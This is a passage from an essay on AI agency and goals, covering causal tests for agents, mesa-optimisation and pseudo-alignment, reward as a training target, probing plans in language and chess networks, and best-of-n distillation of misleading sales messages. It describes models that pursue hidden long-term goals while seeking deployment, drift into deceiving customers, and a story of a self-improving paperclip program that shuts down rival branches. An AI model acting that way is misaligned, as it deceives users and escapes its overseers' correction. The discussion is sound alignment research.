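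Some of these are contrived. For any system that always does the same thing in the same situation, we can imagine an environment in which any departure from its actual behaviour makes success permanently impossible, so its behaviour is the only optimal one. Orseau and colleagues try to separate agents from non-agents by their behaviour, but the formal companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, questions whether this can be done at all, given that such environments can always be constructed.

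The beliefs in a permissible interpretation can also differ from what the evidence supports. Suppose a system has a 90 percent chance of succeeding on its first step and entering room X, and otherwise enters room Y without succeeding. It can't tell the rooms apart. A second success in X would require action A, while a first success in Y requires action B. The system should choose B, because its choice matters only if it hasn't already succeeded. An observer could then say it acts as if it believed it was in Y, although it is nine times as likely to be in X. McGregor and colleagues show that such interpretations stay consistent over time if we update the system's supposed beliefs on the assumption that it hasn't yet succeeded. That consistency can fail for systems with limited memory.

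The walker shows how permissive their standard is. On a finite grid, a random walk eventually reaches every cell with probability 1. With no deadline, the unselected walker is already an optimal agent for reaching the red square, so adding a selector can't improve on it. The selector makes a difference only if we also consider how soon the walker arrives, or how much the goal shortens our description of its path. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet rank interpretations by how natural or useful they are. They suspect that such a ranking would depend on the limits on what a system can remember and calculate.

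## The causal test: would it act differently if its actions had other effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe stops water as well as a device designed for the job, but it isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if someone widened the pipe.

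The definition builds on Dennett's idea that agents act for reasons, but applying it takes more than observing a system's behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that the calculation by Orseau and colleagues uses only what a system actually does, so it could wrongly classify the rock as an agent. Their test is to change the consequences of the system's actions and check whether its policy changes too.

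### A mouse on ice

In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

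If it goes left, the probability is 0.30, so a mouse that wants cheese should go right.

Suppose we put the cheese on the right only one time in ten. Going left becomes the better choice, with a 0.70 probability of reaching the cheese. The same happens if we leave the cheese alone and make the floor so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way (p = 0.25). If we make both changes, going right is best again. A real mouse could learn to adjust to these changes. A clockwork mouse that always turns right would do equally well at the start, but it would keep turning right after either change alone.

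Kenton and colleagues represent this with a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the second responds when we change only the first. The basic variables are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each also has a mechanism variable, which sets how it depends on the others. The mechanism for the position is the slip probability, the mechanism for getting the cheese is the cheese's usual location, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule. Pushing the mouse left once changes its position but no mechanism, whereas changing the ice for every trial changes the slip probability, and the mouse can learn about that change and respond.

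The paper's first algorithm finds the arrows by experiment. It changes one variable while holding all but one of the others fixed, and draws an arrow from the first variable to the second if the second responds. For the mouse, it finds that the decision rule responds to both the ice and the cheese's location.

The algorithm then separates ends from means by cutting links. If someone hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse is, the mouse has no reason to respond to the ice, so the mouse's position mattered only as a means. The mouse would still respond to the cheese's location if getting cheese had no further effects, and would stop only if its choice no longer affected anything. Kenton and colleagues call the arrow representing this kind of response terminal.

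The second algorithm uses the terminal arrows to find the agents. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility (something a decision aims at) if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

MEG left open whether a shop's system would still pursue clicks if they stopped leading to sales. Cutting links helps answer this. We can break the connection between clicks and sales, let the system learn that it is broken, and then change which messages attract clicks. If the system switches to the messages that now attract clicks, it pursues clicks for their own sake.

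Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms recover the correct diagram under strong assumptions, including that every agent knows about each change and responds to it optimally. Real systems rarely manage this, so a system that fails the test may have a goal but lack information or skill. The method also merges a person and a robot with the same utility into one agent, which Kenton and colleagues consider an error. It would presumably also merge several models working towards one score.

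### Thermostats and frozen policies

A thermostat switches on a heater when a room is cold. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches the cooler on in a cold room, even though this makes the room colder, so it fails the test. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat isn't an agent by itself, but that it is one together with the process that created it.

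Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about reinforcement learning. Once training ends, a learned policy generally isn't an agent, because it won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects. The training process is an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

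In a long comment on *Discovering Agents*, Roman Leventov points out that most readers think of agents as physical systems and would find it highly counterintuitive to treat a thermostat plus its creation process as an agent with a goal. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, offered a possible refinement in the comments on zac_kenton's post (2022), also called *Discovering Agents*. He distinguishes "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves, from systems that inherit their agency from design, training or evolution. A spinal reflex has only inherited agency, because evolution under other conditions would have produced a different reflex. A person is a proper agent because people can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

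Everitt described these thoughts as half-developed, but the distinction matters in practice. What the designers would have done doesn't help someone sitting in a room that is getting colder. The process that created the thermostat can correct it only if that process is still running.

### The actor and the critic

Many reinforcement learning systems have two parts. An actor chooses an action, A. A critic outputs a list, Q, of the expected reward for each possible action. The action affects the state of the world, S, which determines the reward, R.

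Kenton and colleagues model the actor as following the critic's advice, so the actor's utility is Y = Q(A), the critic's estimate for the action the actor chose. The critic's utility is −(R − Y)², which is zero when the estimate equals the reward R and negative otherwise.

For example, suppose going left brings a reward of 1, going right brings 3, and the critic's estimates are correct. The actor goes right. Someone then changes the world so that going right brings 0. If we hold the critic's estimates fixed, the actor still goes right, because 3 is still the highest estimate, and the critic's utility falls from 0 to −(0 − 3)² = −9. If we let the critic adjust, it lowers its estimate for going right to 0, and the actor switches to left.

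The critic's rule therefore responds directly to how actions change the state, while the actor's rule responds only to the critic. The algorithms classify them as two agents with different utilities, neither of which is the reward. The actor gets high utility from a high estimate even if the estimate is false, and the critic gets high utility from correctly predicting a reward even if the reward is poor. Together, though, they tend to choose actions that bring more reward, and they change their actions when the world changes.

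This also requires good estimates for actions that the actor doesn't take. If the critic had valued going right at 0 from the start, the actor would have gone left every time and the critic's utility would have been perfect. Training programs usually avoid this by making the actor try other actions occasionally.

A diagram that shows the critic as the only agent can hide the system's drive towards reward. We might draw it this way because the actor only picks the highest number on a list, so it seems like a simple mechanism. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had raised a diagram like this as a reason to doubt a common method of analysing incentives. Under that method, an agent has an incentive to control a variable only if the variable lies on a path from the agent's decision to its utility. Neither the state nor the reward lies on such a path in the critic-only diagram, so the method implies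 that the system isn't trying to influence either. Kenton and colleagues say this is wrong, because in any practical sense the system is trying to influence both.

Kenton and colleagues' algorithms avoid the mistake by identifying the actor as an agent too. But the incentive method was designed for a single agent, so it doesn't apply to the corrected diagram. They say that a version for several agents would have to capture the joint influence of the actor and critic.

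A coarser diagram already shows that influence. It leaves out the exchange between actor and critic and treats the whole system as one agent, whose action changes the state and so the reward. The state and the reward now lie on the path, so the method finds an incentive to control them. Kenton and colleagues accept both the two-agent and one-agent diagrams as accurate at different levels of detail, while Leventov thinks a single agent is the best model. In the comments, zac_kenton expects that simplifying a diagram can change the number of agents but not whether there are any.

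Someone who examined each part separately could therefore correctly report that neither has the reward as its utility, and still miss what the whole system is doing.

### Applying the test to best-of-n

Kenton and colleagues don't discuss best-of-n, so this is an application of their test and not one of their results.

The simplest experiment is to change the scorer. If the shop's scorer starts ranking misleading messages last instead of first, the shop almost stops sending them, even though the base model's weights and probabilities stay the same. The selector's choices respond to what scores well, so by this test the selector, or the loop that contains it, is an agent with the score as its utility, and the base model is not.

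However, the shop wants sales, and the score only predicts them. Suppose customers learn to recognise misleading offers and stop buying from shops that send them. If the developers trained the scorer on old sales data and then froze it, it will still rank misleading messages first, and the shop will keep sending them. Because both the scorer and the base model are frozen, the loop fails the test with respect to sales, as the thermostat does.

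The loop can adapt if the scores depend on information about the customers. The shop could retrain the scorer on recent sales, or send each draft to a few customers and keep the one that sells best. It could also predict sales with a model of customers that accounts for the change.

This kind of link can be dangerous as well as useful. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to score a recommender system by the clicks a user model predicts, rather than by real clicks, so that the system has no incentive to change people's opinions. But if developers train the user model on past behaviour, a change in how recommendations influence people will change the model's predictions, and so the recommender's policy. The system then adapts to its own influence on people, which the proposal was supposed to prevent. Whether this happens depends on how the developers obtain the predictions, which the original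 diagram doesn't show.

Suppose someone reverses the grid walker's controls so that every move takes it in the opposite direction.

| System | What it does with reversed controls | Adapts? |
|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | Wanders as before | No |
| Selector with the old distance formula | Walks away from the red square | No |
| Selector that tries each move and measures the result | Heads for the red square | Yes |
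| Trained walker with frozen weights | Walks away from the red square | No |
| Trained walker whose training continues | Walks away at first, then relearns | Yes |

With normal controls, every system except the bare generator heads for the square, even if we move the square. Reversing the controls shows which systems respond to the real effects of their moves and which rely on a fixed assumption about those effects.

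An accurate simulator would work as well as trying each move. When Khattar and colleagues gave their robot a faulty simulator, selection lost most of its safety benefit. They changed the simulator rather than the robot's world, but either change creates the same kind of mismatch between the two.

A system that adapts well enough to many different changes must contain an accurate model in some form. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove this in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* for systems that are told what has changed and must choose without retraining. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them, so choosing well requires knowing how the treatment affects their diseases and symptoms. If a system chooses nearly optimally across a large enough set of changes, we can reconstruct an approximate causal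 model of its environment from its choices alone.

The proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as classifying an image, though Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to others. It also doesn't establish where the causal model is. In a loop of search and selection, the causal model could be in the base model's weights or in a simulator that the selector uses.

### Frozen models that adapt

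Richens and Everitt's result allows for a policy that adapts with its weights frozen, as long as it can take in information about the change. People can give a language model this information in the prompt.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, applied a similar test to GPT-4. They say an agent acts in order to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent once that outcome was guaranteed anyway. They gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana" once. When a user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user's question already suggested a banana, it simply agreed. When the question suggested an apple, it still hinted at a banana.

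Another of their examples shows how hard such tests are to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or it may have recognised this from the start, and the name led it to prioritise avoiding harm over being helpful. A sentence added to a prompt to guarantee an outcome can also change what the model recognises and which aim it prioritises.

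A harder test is to change the environment without telling the model. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) began with command-line tasks that a model had solved. They changed something each solution relied on, such as permission to write to a particular folder. They left the instructions and the criterion for success the same, and kept only tasks that a model could still solve.

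On one set of 140 tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1 to 53.4 percent. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 97.0 to 74.5 percent. When the instructions described the change, the models recovered 71.7 percent of the loss on average. The models therefore adapted in many cases with frozen weights, even when they had to discover the change themselves.

Many of the failures came after the model had noticed the change. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised it in about 80 percent of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5 percent and Grok in 47.1 percent. Both had the same instructions, and Grok more often repeated an approach that had already failed. This looks more like limited skill than a missing goal.

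Training affects how well a model adapts later, when its weights are frozen. Singh and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on ordinary tasks, which raised its success rate from 36.3 to 56.9 percent on unchanged tasks but only from 7.1 to 11.1 percent on changed ones. When they replaced half of the training tasks with changed versions, the success rate on new changed tasks reached 27.6 percent, with almost no loss on unchanged ones.

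In these experiments, the system that adapts is arguably the model together with the text of its current attempt. The weights supply a general ability to revise a plan, but only the text records what the model has discovered about the folder. If someone deletes the text and restarts the task, the model will probably make the same wrong assumption again.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree in *Agency from a causal perspective*. They use Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others, and put language models in the last group because people can teach them through prompts. They also suggest measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, and to which changes. On this approach, agency is also a matter of degree, and a frozen language model has much more of it than a thermostat.

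### The choice of variables

The test requires us to distinguish a policy from the actions it produces, but physical systems have no built-in division between the two. The researcher Ryan Carey raised this objection in the comments on zac_kenton's post. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. Everitt replied that repeated trials provide a natural division, because earlier results can change the policy used in later trials. But Leventov pointed out that people can change their policy in response to a single event. A language model can also do so partway through a task.

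Whether a language model passes the test depends on what we count as its policy. If the policy is the complete rule that assigns probabilities to the next token after every possible text, no prompt can change it, and the model fails. If the policy is how the model carries out the current task, one sentence in the prompt can change it, and the model may pass. The selector's policy is ambiguous in the same way. Its rule, "Return the candidate with the highest score", never changes, but rewriting the scorer changes which messages it returns.

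Kenton and colleagues concede that their verdicts depend on which variables we include in the diagram. Their example has three: a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. With all three included, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if we instead leave out whether the readings are correct, the thermometer becomes the goal.

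Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this is true of agency in general. They start from a definition in which an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer has to make a choice before judging each condition, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

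The boundary around a person using a stick could include the stick or leave it out. For the source of action, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues' point about the choice of variables. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could count as having the goal of 20 degrees, unless we add a principle that rules out trivial goals. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change. Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work.

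Their argument is convincing as far as it goes, but it doesn't make all frames equally good for a given purpose. They leave open how to choose one, and mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible standard. For someone responsible for a system in use, a sensible rule is to include the processes that can still change it. If the shop retrains its scorer every week, the retraining belongs in the diagram, and the loop can respond to customers within about a week. If the developers have frozen the scorer and moved on to other work, a diagram that includes them would wrongly imply that they will still correct the system.

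## Goals in the weights: what training leaves behind

After training ends and the developers delete the scorer, a network has only its weights and its current input. If it still reaches the same outcome from many starting points, as the trained walker does, something in the weights must be steering it. This is the simplest argument for placing goals in the weights, and it holds even if Kenton and colleagues are right that a frozen policy generally isn't an agent. But it doesn't show what in the weights does the steering. The network might store a target and compute how to reach it, or it might store many habits that led to the target during training.

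### A target or a set of habits

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two objectives. Training uses the base objective, such as average reward, to choose between versions of a network. If the finished network is a mesa-optimiser, meaning that it searches through options itself, it has its own objective, called the mesa-objective, which it uses to choose between outputs. Programmers write only the base objective. The mesa-objective is whatever training happened to find that scored well. Once training is over, only the mesa-objective affects what the network does.

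Suppose developers reward a network for reaching doors, and every door in the training mazes is red. A network that aims for doors and one that aims for red things then earn exactly the same reward, and either one's training record would look perfect. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the first network goes to a door, while the second goes to a red object and may be just as skilful at getting there. Hubinger and colleagues call the second network pseudo-aligned.

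Hubinger and colleagues compare training to evolution, which selected organisms for spreading their genes. Most organisms, such as plants, just carry out heuristics that evolution selected. People also plan, but towards goals of their own, and some decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this only as an analogy and don't expect it to hold up under close scrutiny.

A rival view is that selection mostly leaves habits, even in creatures with brains. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, who describe organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximisers. Natural selection can only preserve traits that worked in the past, not adjust one animal's behaviour to its present situation. If taste buds adjusted to maximise fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would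 start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reinforcement learning won't generally produce a reward optimiser, meaning an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task unrewarded. Reward changes a network by strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded action. If someone rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its routines for spotting and grabbing rubbish. The robot may later learn that a button delivers the reward, but its existing routines give it no reason to press the button.

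The fact that training selects for high reward doesn't show that it produces networks that want reward. Turner points out that training selects equally strongly for everything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching the goal and reaching red things as much as it favours seeking reward. Turner accepts that this doesn't rule out a trained network that wants reward.

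The argument is also limited in range, because Turner's essay is about methods that adjust action probabilities without planning and doesn't analyse training that starts from a language model. Such a model has already been trained on a lot of text about rewards and scores, so it may contain computations about reward that further training can strengthen. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disagrees with Turner and thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The disagreement is partly about which system we mean. AlphaGo Zero's search compares moves by their estimated chance of winning, which is what its reward measures, so the search loop optimizes for reward even if the network alone only tends to pick good moves.

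*Two notions of a goal* makes a related distinction between a success metric, which guides learning, and the target states that an agent learns to pursue. A frozen network pursues only its learned targets, while an agent that keeps learning uses both the metric and the targets, because it has to weigh a reliable option against trying something that may be better.

We can't tell from a model's good behaviour in training what motivates it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) considers a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. Three kinds of motivation could earn the maximum reward. The agent might want reward itself, or it might want some long-term outcome and seek high reward so that it gets deployed and can pursue that outcome. Or it might have a patchwork of narrower drives, such as passing tests and pleasing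 the reward model, that together produce the same behaviour. A patchwork does badly in unfamiliar situations, so varied training should favour more general motives. But developers may use only a handful of reward functions, in which case one drive for each would be enough.

### What the weights are for

The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander define a thing's purpose by its history rather than its present behaviour. On their account, a thing is for whatever its predecessors did that explains why it exists now. Hearts are for pumping blood because earlier hearts helped their owners survive and reproduce by pumping blood. A stopped heart is still for pumping, which is why we can say it has failed.

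Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training can give weights a function, much as natural selection does for traits. Training keeps settings that reduce the network's errors, and natural selection keeps traits that help organisms reproduce. Genetic mutations are random, whereas training adjusts weights in the direction of fewer errors, but Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference doesn't matter, since either process gives us a standard for normal and abnormal operation.

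The purpose of the trained walker's weights is therefore to reach the red square. If a damaged memory chip changed some of the weights and the walker started going to a corner, this would be a malfunction on the historical account. An observer who attributes whatever goal best predicts the behaviour would say that the walker's goal is now to reach the corner.

But history often fits more than one purpose. Toads have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects, and it helped their ancestors catch flies. Neander concludes that the state represents small, dark, moving objects. Someone else could say that it represents flies, since catching flies kept the toads alive. Similarly, the training history of the network in the maze fits both a goal of reaching doors and a goal of reaching red things.

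The historical account also has the strange consequence that two physically identical beings can differ in whether they have thoughts. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning destroying him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turning a dead tree into his exact physical replica. "Swampman" would walk and talk like Davidson, but Davidson denied that it would have thoughts or mean anything by its words, because it had never learned those words from anyone or encountered the things they refer to.

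We can imagine a swamp version of the trained walker. Suppose the trained walker's network has 100 weights of 8 bits each. A program that writes random bits would produce the same file about once in 10^241 attempts. A walker with those accidental weights would head for the red square as reliably as the trained one, and every test of its behaviour or internal activity would give the same result. On the historical account, though, the accidental weights aren't for anything, and the accidental walker can't malfunction.

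That is a good reason not to use the historical account to predict behaviour. An inspector who knows that a file matches a dangerous model bit for bit should treat it as equally dangerous, however it was made. The account is better suited to judging faults. If a shop's model misleads a customer, its training history bears on whether something went wrong in training or training rewarded misleading customers.

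Whether run-time selection could also confer a function depends on whether past success explains why something is still there. A draft that wins under best-of-n goes to the customer, and no later draft is derived from it. The selector's choices don't change the base model's weights or explain why it has them. If the shop keeps using the model because its misleading drafts sell well, a follower of Millikan could say that producing such drafts is part of the model's function. But the relevant selection would then be the shop's choice between models, which happens outside the loop.

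Evolutionary search fits the account much better because its programs have descendants. In the scheduling runs that Oved and colleagues describe, programs that skipped transactions scored well, so the search could build later programs from them that also skipped transactions. By the end of the worst run, skipping transactions had the function of raising the score, even if the first program to do it just had a bug. The programs in the database acquired this function while the language model's weights stayed the same.

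### Reading maps and plans from a language model

To find out whether a network stores a target or only habits, researchers look at its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. They often train a classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact from the activations alone.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* applies this method to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in a task much like the walker's. The model received a complete grid as text, with walls and a goal square, and chose one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The experimenters recorded activations just before and just after the model's written reasoning.

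One probe took these activations and the coordinates of a square and predicted what the square contained. It was right about 70 percent of the time, and 75.7 percent of the time on 11 by 11 grids. A simpler linear probe was right only 39.1 percent of the time on those grids, so the map isn't stored in an easily readable form. The first probe often missed walls and tended to mark several squares around the model's position and the goal, but its best guesses for these two locations were less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids.

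The experimenters then compared the model's moves with its decoded map. On average, 82.5 percent of the moves were optimal on that map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 percent were right on the decoded one, which suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate map and not from a failure to pursue the goal. But the real grid accounted for the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map. In an open area, two of the four directions are often equally good, so some of the matches would occur by chance.

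A second probe predicted the next ten moves at once, so it couldn't build a plausible route from its own earlier guesses. It got the first move right 41.5 percent of the time before the written reasoning and 66.5 percent after it, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Before the reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right in 7.3 percent of cases. Guessing each move at random would achieve this 0.1 percent of the time, but that baseline is easy to beat because routes through a grid often repeat the same move. Reasoning made the next few moves easier to decode but longer plans harder.

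The causal evidence is the weakest. The experimenters replaced activations with ones from a grid where the model or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced every layer's activations at once, and only at the grid text or just before the move. Replacing one layer's activations at the kind of position where they had trained the probes had no effect, so the probes may have read a copy of the information that the model wasn't using.

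### Look-ahead in a chess network

The causal evidence is much stronger for Leela Chess Zero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied its network without external search. The network assigns probabilities to moves in a single pass through 15 layers. It handles each of the 64 squares much as a language model handles a token, so experimenters can see what information it holds at each square.

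The study used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. Each has one winning line, with at least a move, the opponent's reply and the player's second move. A probe on this network correctly identified the destination square of that second move 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

They also tested whether the network used this information by replacing its activations at that landing square, in one of the later layers, with activations from a slightly altered position. This typically cut the odds of the correct first move by enough to lower a 50 percent probability to 13 percent. The same change at almost any other square had far less effect. One of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention values carries information from the landing square of the second move back to that of the first.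 In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that value alone to zero cut the odds by enough to lower a 50 percent probability to below 18 percent.

Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it considers alternative lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, although this varies widely between positions. To be a mesa-optimiser, the network would also have to score the alternatives and keep the best.

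A correct plan may affect the output without determining it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which the winning move was the top move at an intermediate layer but not in the final output, and repeated the look-ahead tests on them. The look-ahead was still present and still raised the probability of the winning move. A probe could predict the second move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles.

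The forgotten solutions were mostly sacrifices, and the network usually replaced them with quiet moves. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safety. When they adjusted the activations in a late layer to make it respond less to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles.

This looks like adaptation-execution inside a network that can also plan. Caution helps in most positions, so training strengthened it, and it sometimes overrides a winning line that the network has already found. The weights also contain an accurate assessment of what wins. The network has a second output that estimates who will win, and in 97 percent of the forgotten puzzles that output rated the position after the winning move above the position after the chosen one. With enough external search, the full program finds the winning move, so in these positions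 the goal of winning predicts the full program's behaviour better than that of the network alone.

Leela's network may look ahead because it learned by imitating the results of a search. But Sandmann and colleagues also cite work by Bush and colleagues, who found planning in a network that had no planner to copy. That network learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, through model-free reinforcement learning.

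### From a plan to a goal

If a probe can decode a plan, the network has information about what it will do. If changing that information changes the behaviour in the expected way, the network also uses it. Neither result shows what the plan is for. The plan "go right, then up" could be a means of reaching the goal square, obeying the prompt, or producing the kind of text that earned high scores in training.

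A plan in the activations is temporary, like the trace that Sen Sharma and colleagues found in a coding model, and in the grid experiment the plan's target came from the prompt. The same study includes a better candidate for a goal that comes from the weights alone. In some grids the experimenters placed a key that opened nothing. The model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and three-quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. When a grid had two equally short routes and one contained a useless key, the model collected the key 67.3 percent of the time, though nothing in the task required it. The study suggests that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and the attraction persists where keys no longer help.

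Goldstein and Levinstein ask what else a language model would need to have desires. They take having a mind, in the everyday sense of having beliefs, desires and intentions, to require both internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They find strong evidence for the representations, since activations carry information about the world, mirror the structure of what they represent, and affect what the model writes. In one study they cite, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for a rhyming word before writing the line that would end with it.

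They consider it an open question whether models have the dispositions that desires require. It is easy to describe a coding agent in terms of beliefs and desires when it breaks a task into parts, writes the code, runs tests and changes its plan when a test fails. But its objective comes from the user, it usually begins each session with no memory, and small changes in the prompt can change its behaviour a lot. They think this instability may be the most serious objection to attributing desires to a model.

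One possible reply is that each session creates a separate agent with its own desires, which resembles Chalmers's view that one set of weights can support many bearers. Another is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, produces different behaviour in different settings. Only the second reply puts a lasting goal in the weights. Of the two requirements, Goldstein and Levinstein associate representations mainly with the language model, and dispositions to act mainly with the chatbot that developers build on it.

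Anthropic's *Persona selection model* proposes another bearer of goals, a character called the Assistant that the network simulates. On this theory, the character's traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves, and the weights would hold the character's goals roughly as an actor's memory holds Hamlet's. Anthropic leaves open whether later training also gives the network goals of its own, beyond producing plausible text.

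### Moving a search into the weights

Developers can deliberately transfer the results of selection into a network. In expert iteration, a search improves on the network's choices, the network is trained to imitate the improved choices, and the next search uses the better network. Leela's network, for example, is trained to match how often a search guided by a Leela network visited each move. Sandmann and colleagues see a parallel in language models that reason in writing, where reinforcement learning trains the model on chains of reasoning that reached a correct answer.

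Best-of-n distillation applies the same idea to a simpler selector. Take the shop whose model writes misleading messages 1 percent of the time, with a scorer that always prefers them. It draws 10 drafts, sends the best, and trains the model on the messages it sent. Suppose the model learns to imitate them perfectly. The chance of an honest message under best-of-10 is 0.99^10, or 90.4 percent, so after one round the model writes honest messages 90.4 percent of the time on its first draft. The next round raises this figure to the tenth power again, which gives 0.99^100. After k rounds, the model alone misleads with probability

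1 − (1 − p)^(n^k).

Three rounds of best-of-10 therefore have the same effect as one round of best-of-1,000, although the shop never draws more than 10 drafts per message. We can see where the tendency lies at each stage by removing the selector or reversing its scorer so that honest messages score higher.

| Rounds of training | Misleading with the selector | Selector removed | Scorer reversed |
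|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% | 1% | almost never |
| 1 | 63% | 9.6% | almost never |
| 2 | 99.996% | 63% | 1% |
| 3 | almost always | 99.996% | 99.96% |

At the start, the preference for misleading messages is in the selector. After two rounds, the model misleads most of the time on its own, but an engineer can still fix the shop's messages by reversing the scorer. After three rounds, reversing the scorer hardly helps, because the model almost never writes an honest draft for the selector to choose. The engineer then has to retrain the model or restore an older copy of the weights.

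Different tests therefore place the change of bearer in different rounds. On the historical account, the weights acquire their function in the first round, because the model now writes as it does partly as a result of which messages scored well. If the test is whether the model misleads without help, the change comes in the second round, and if it is whether the model misleads in spite of the selector, in the third. Training copies the tendency into the weights rather than moving it there, since the original scorer still gives misleading messages higher scores.

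The model may have copied only a habit. It was trained on the messages the selector kept, but not on the scorer or the sales predictions behind the scores. If customers learned to avoid misleading offers and the shop updated its scorer, a loop with the original model would switch to honest messages straight away, while a loop with the model from round three would keep sending misleading ones.

Judging by the chess network, a model trained by imitation can sometimes learn more than a habit. The network learned to look ahead even though its training data contained the results of searches, not the lines of play they had explored. Perhaps looking ahead was the easiest way to match the search's choices across so many different positions. By the same reasoning, a model trained on messages for thousands of different products and audiences might learn to estimate what sells, while one trained on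 messages for a single product might learn only to repeat stock phrases such as "ends tonight".

We could test this by removing the selector and describing in the prompt a new group of customers who ignore deadlines but trust false reviews. A model that has learned to estimate sales should start inventing reviews, while a model with only the habit would keep saying that the offer ends tonight.

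## Goals in the whole loop: agents built from parts that are not agents

Training can leave a goal in a model's weights, but a loop built around the model may also pursue a goal that the weights don't contain. The selected walker is a simple example. The writer Veedrac imagines a far more capable one in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), a short story that also makes an argument.

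### A program for getting paperclips

The model in the story only predicts text. It has no wants, keeps no memory between calls, and can do about ten seconds' worth of human thought per call. Its owner asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, the model writes a short script. The script prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

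The argument has three steps:

1. A model can answer questions well without wanting anything or planning far ahead, because training made it good at answering.
2. A good answer to a practical question may be a program that calls the model many times. To write one, the model only needs to know that language models can write simple code and to judge that this would help.
3. Once someone runs the program, it pursues the goal in the question. Each call is as short and forgetful as before, but the program carries results from one call to the next.

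The owner in the story reads the script and decides not to run it. Veedrac imagines what might have happened if it had been run. One call identifies poor coordination between the calls and proposes telling later ones how much time is left. Other calls rewrite the program to do this. One branch starts saving its results in a database, becomes better organised than the rest and shuts them down. The weights never change, and the improvements build up in stored programs and text, as they do in evolutionary search.

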